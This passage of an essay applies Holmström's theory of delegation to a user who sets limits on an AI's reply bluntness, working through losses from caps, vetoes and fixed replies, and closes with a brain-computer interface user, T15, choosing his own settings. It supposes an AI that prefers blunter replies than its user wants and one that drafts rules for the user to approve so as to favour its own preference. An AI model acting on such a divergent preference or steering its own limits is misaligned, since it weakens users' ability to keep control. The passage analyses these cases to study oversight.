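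The AI can then go no higher than 0.33. A slow writer who sets a rule can limit the AI more tightly than a fast writer who deals with each reply separately.

But the right reply usually depends on the conversation. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* is the classic analysis of this problem. In it, a principal, here the user, decides which choices to permit. An agent, here the AI, sees the circumstances and picks one of the permitted choices.

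Suppose replies range from 0 (very tactful) to 1 (very blunt). The right level is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the AI can see what it is. The AI always prefers to be 0.2 blunter than the user would like. If nothing limits the AI's choice, the user's loss is the square of that gap, 0.2² = 0.04, every time.

If the user sets a maximum *c*, the AI chooses a level 0.2 above the right one, or *c* if that is lower. The maximum therefore binds only when the right level is above *c* − 0.2. The best *c* is the average right level in those cases, which is halfway between *c* − 0.2 and 1, so *c* is 0.8. This lowers the expected loss to about 0.029. A user who didn't trust the AI and fixed every reply at 0.5 would lose 0.083 on average.

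So the user does best to set a limit and let the AI choose within it. But in 60 per cent of cases the AI's preferred reply is already within the limit, so the AI chooses that reply. The limit rules out the bluntest replies but doesn't correct the AI's general tendency to be too blunt.

If the AI prefers replies that are *b* too blunt, the user's best limit is a maximum of 1 − *b*, as long as *b* is no more than one half. If *b* is larger, the user should fix every reply at 0.5 and do without the AI's knowledge. The same applies to an AI that always wants 1, since it would always choose the maximum the user set.

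A user who sets the limits has much more power than one who can only veto, because the user decides which options the AI can choose from. The theory gives some support to the claim that people can stay in charge this way, provided that they set the limits themselves and that the limits hold.

Limits cover only what the user has thought of. If a reply has ten features with two options each and the user fixes three, the AI can still choose among 2⁷ = 128 replies. A user might set a maximum for bluntness but no limit on which products the replies recommend. The software must also be able to check the limit. It can easily enforce a rule that shares make up no more than 80 per cent of someone's savings, but not a rule that it should never put words in their mouth.

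The user also has to be able to change a limit when circumstances change. If the best replies in the afternoon are at 0.5 but the morning's rule still fixes replies at 0.3, the user loses 0.04 on each reply until they revise the rule, and a fast AI could send thousands of replies before then.

Users may find limits hard to write and ask the AI to draft them. If they can only accept or refuse the draft, the AI is the proposer again. In the original example, the user's ideal is 0.3 and having no rule results in 0, so the AI could propose a rule that fixes every reply at 0.6. The user would be no better protected than when vetoing replies one by one, and a single careless approval would affect every reply.

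T15 already sets some limits of his own. He can change the cursor's speed, adjust how readily the system registers a click, turn on a profanity filter, and stop the system from recording his data. The researchers decided which settings to offer, and he depended on them to build anything else, but they did add features he asked for. At his request, certain words now trigger sound effects, including a sad trombone, when he plays a sentence aloud.
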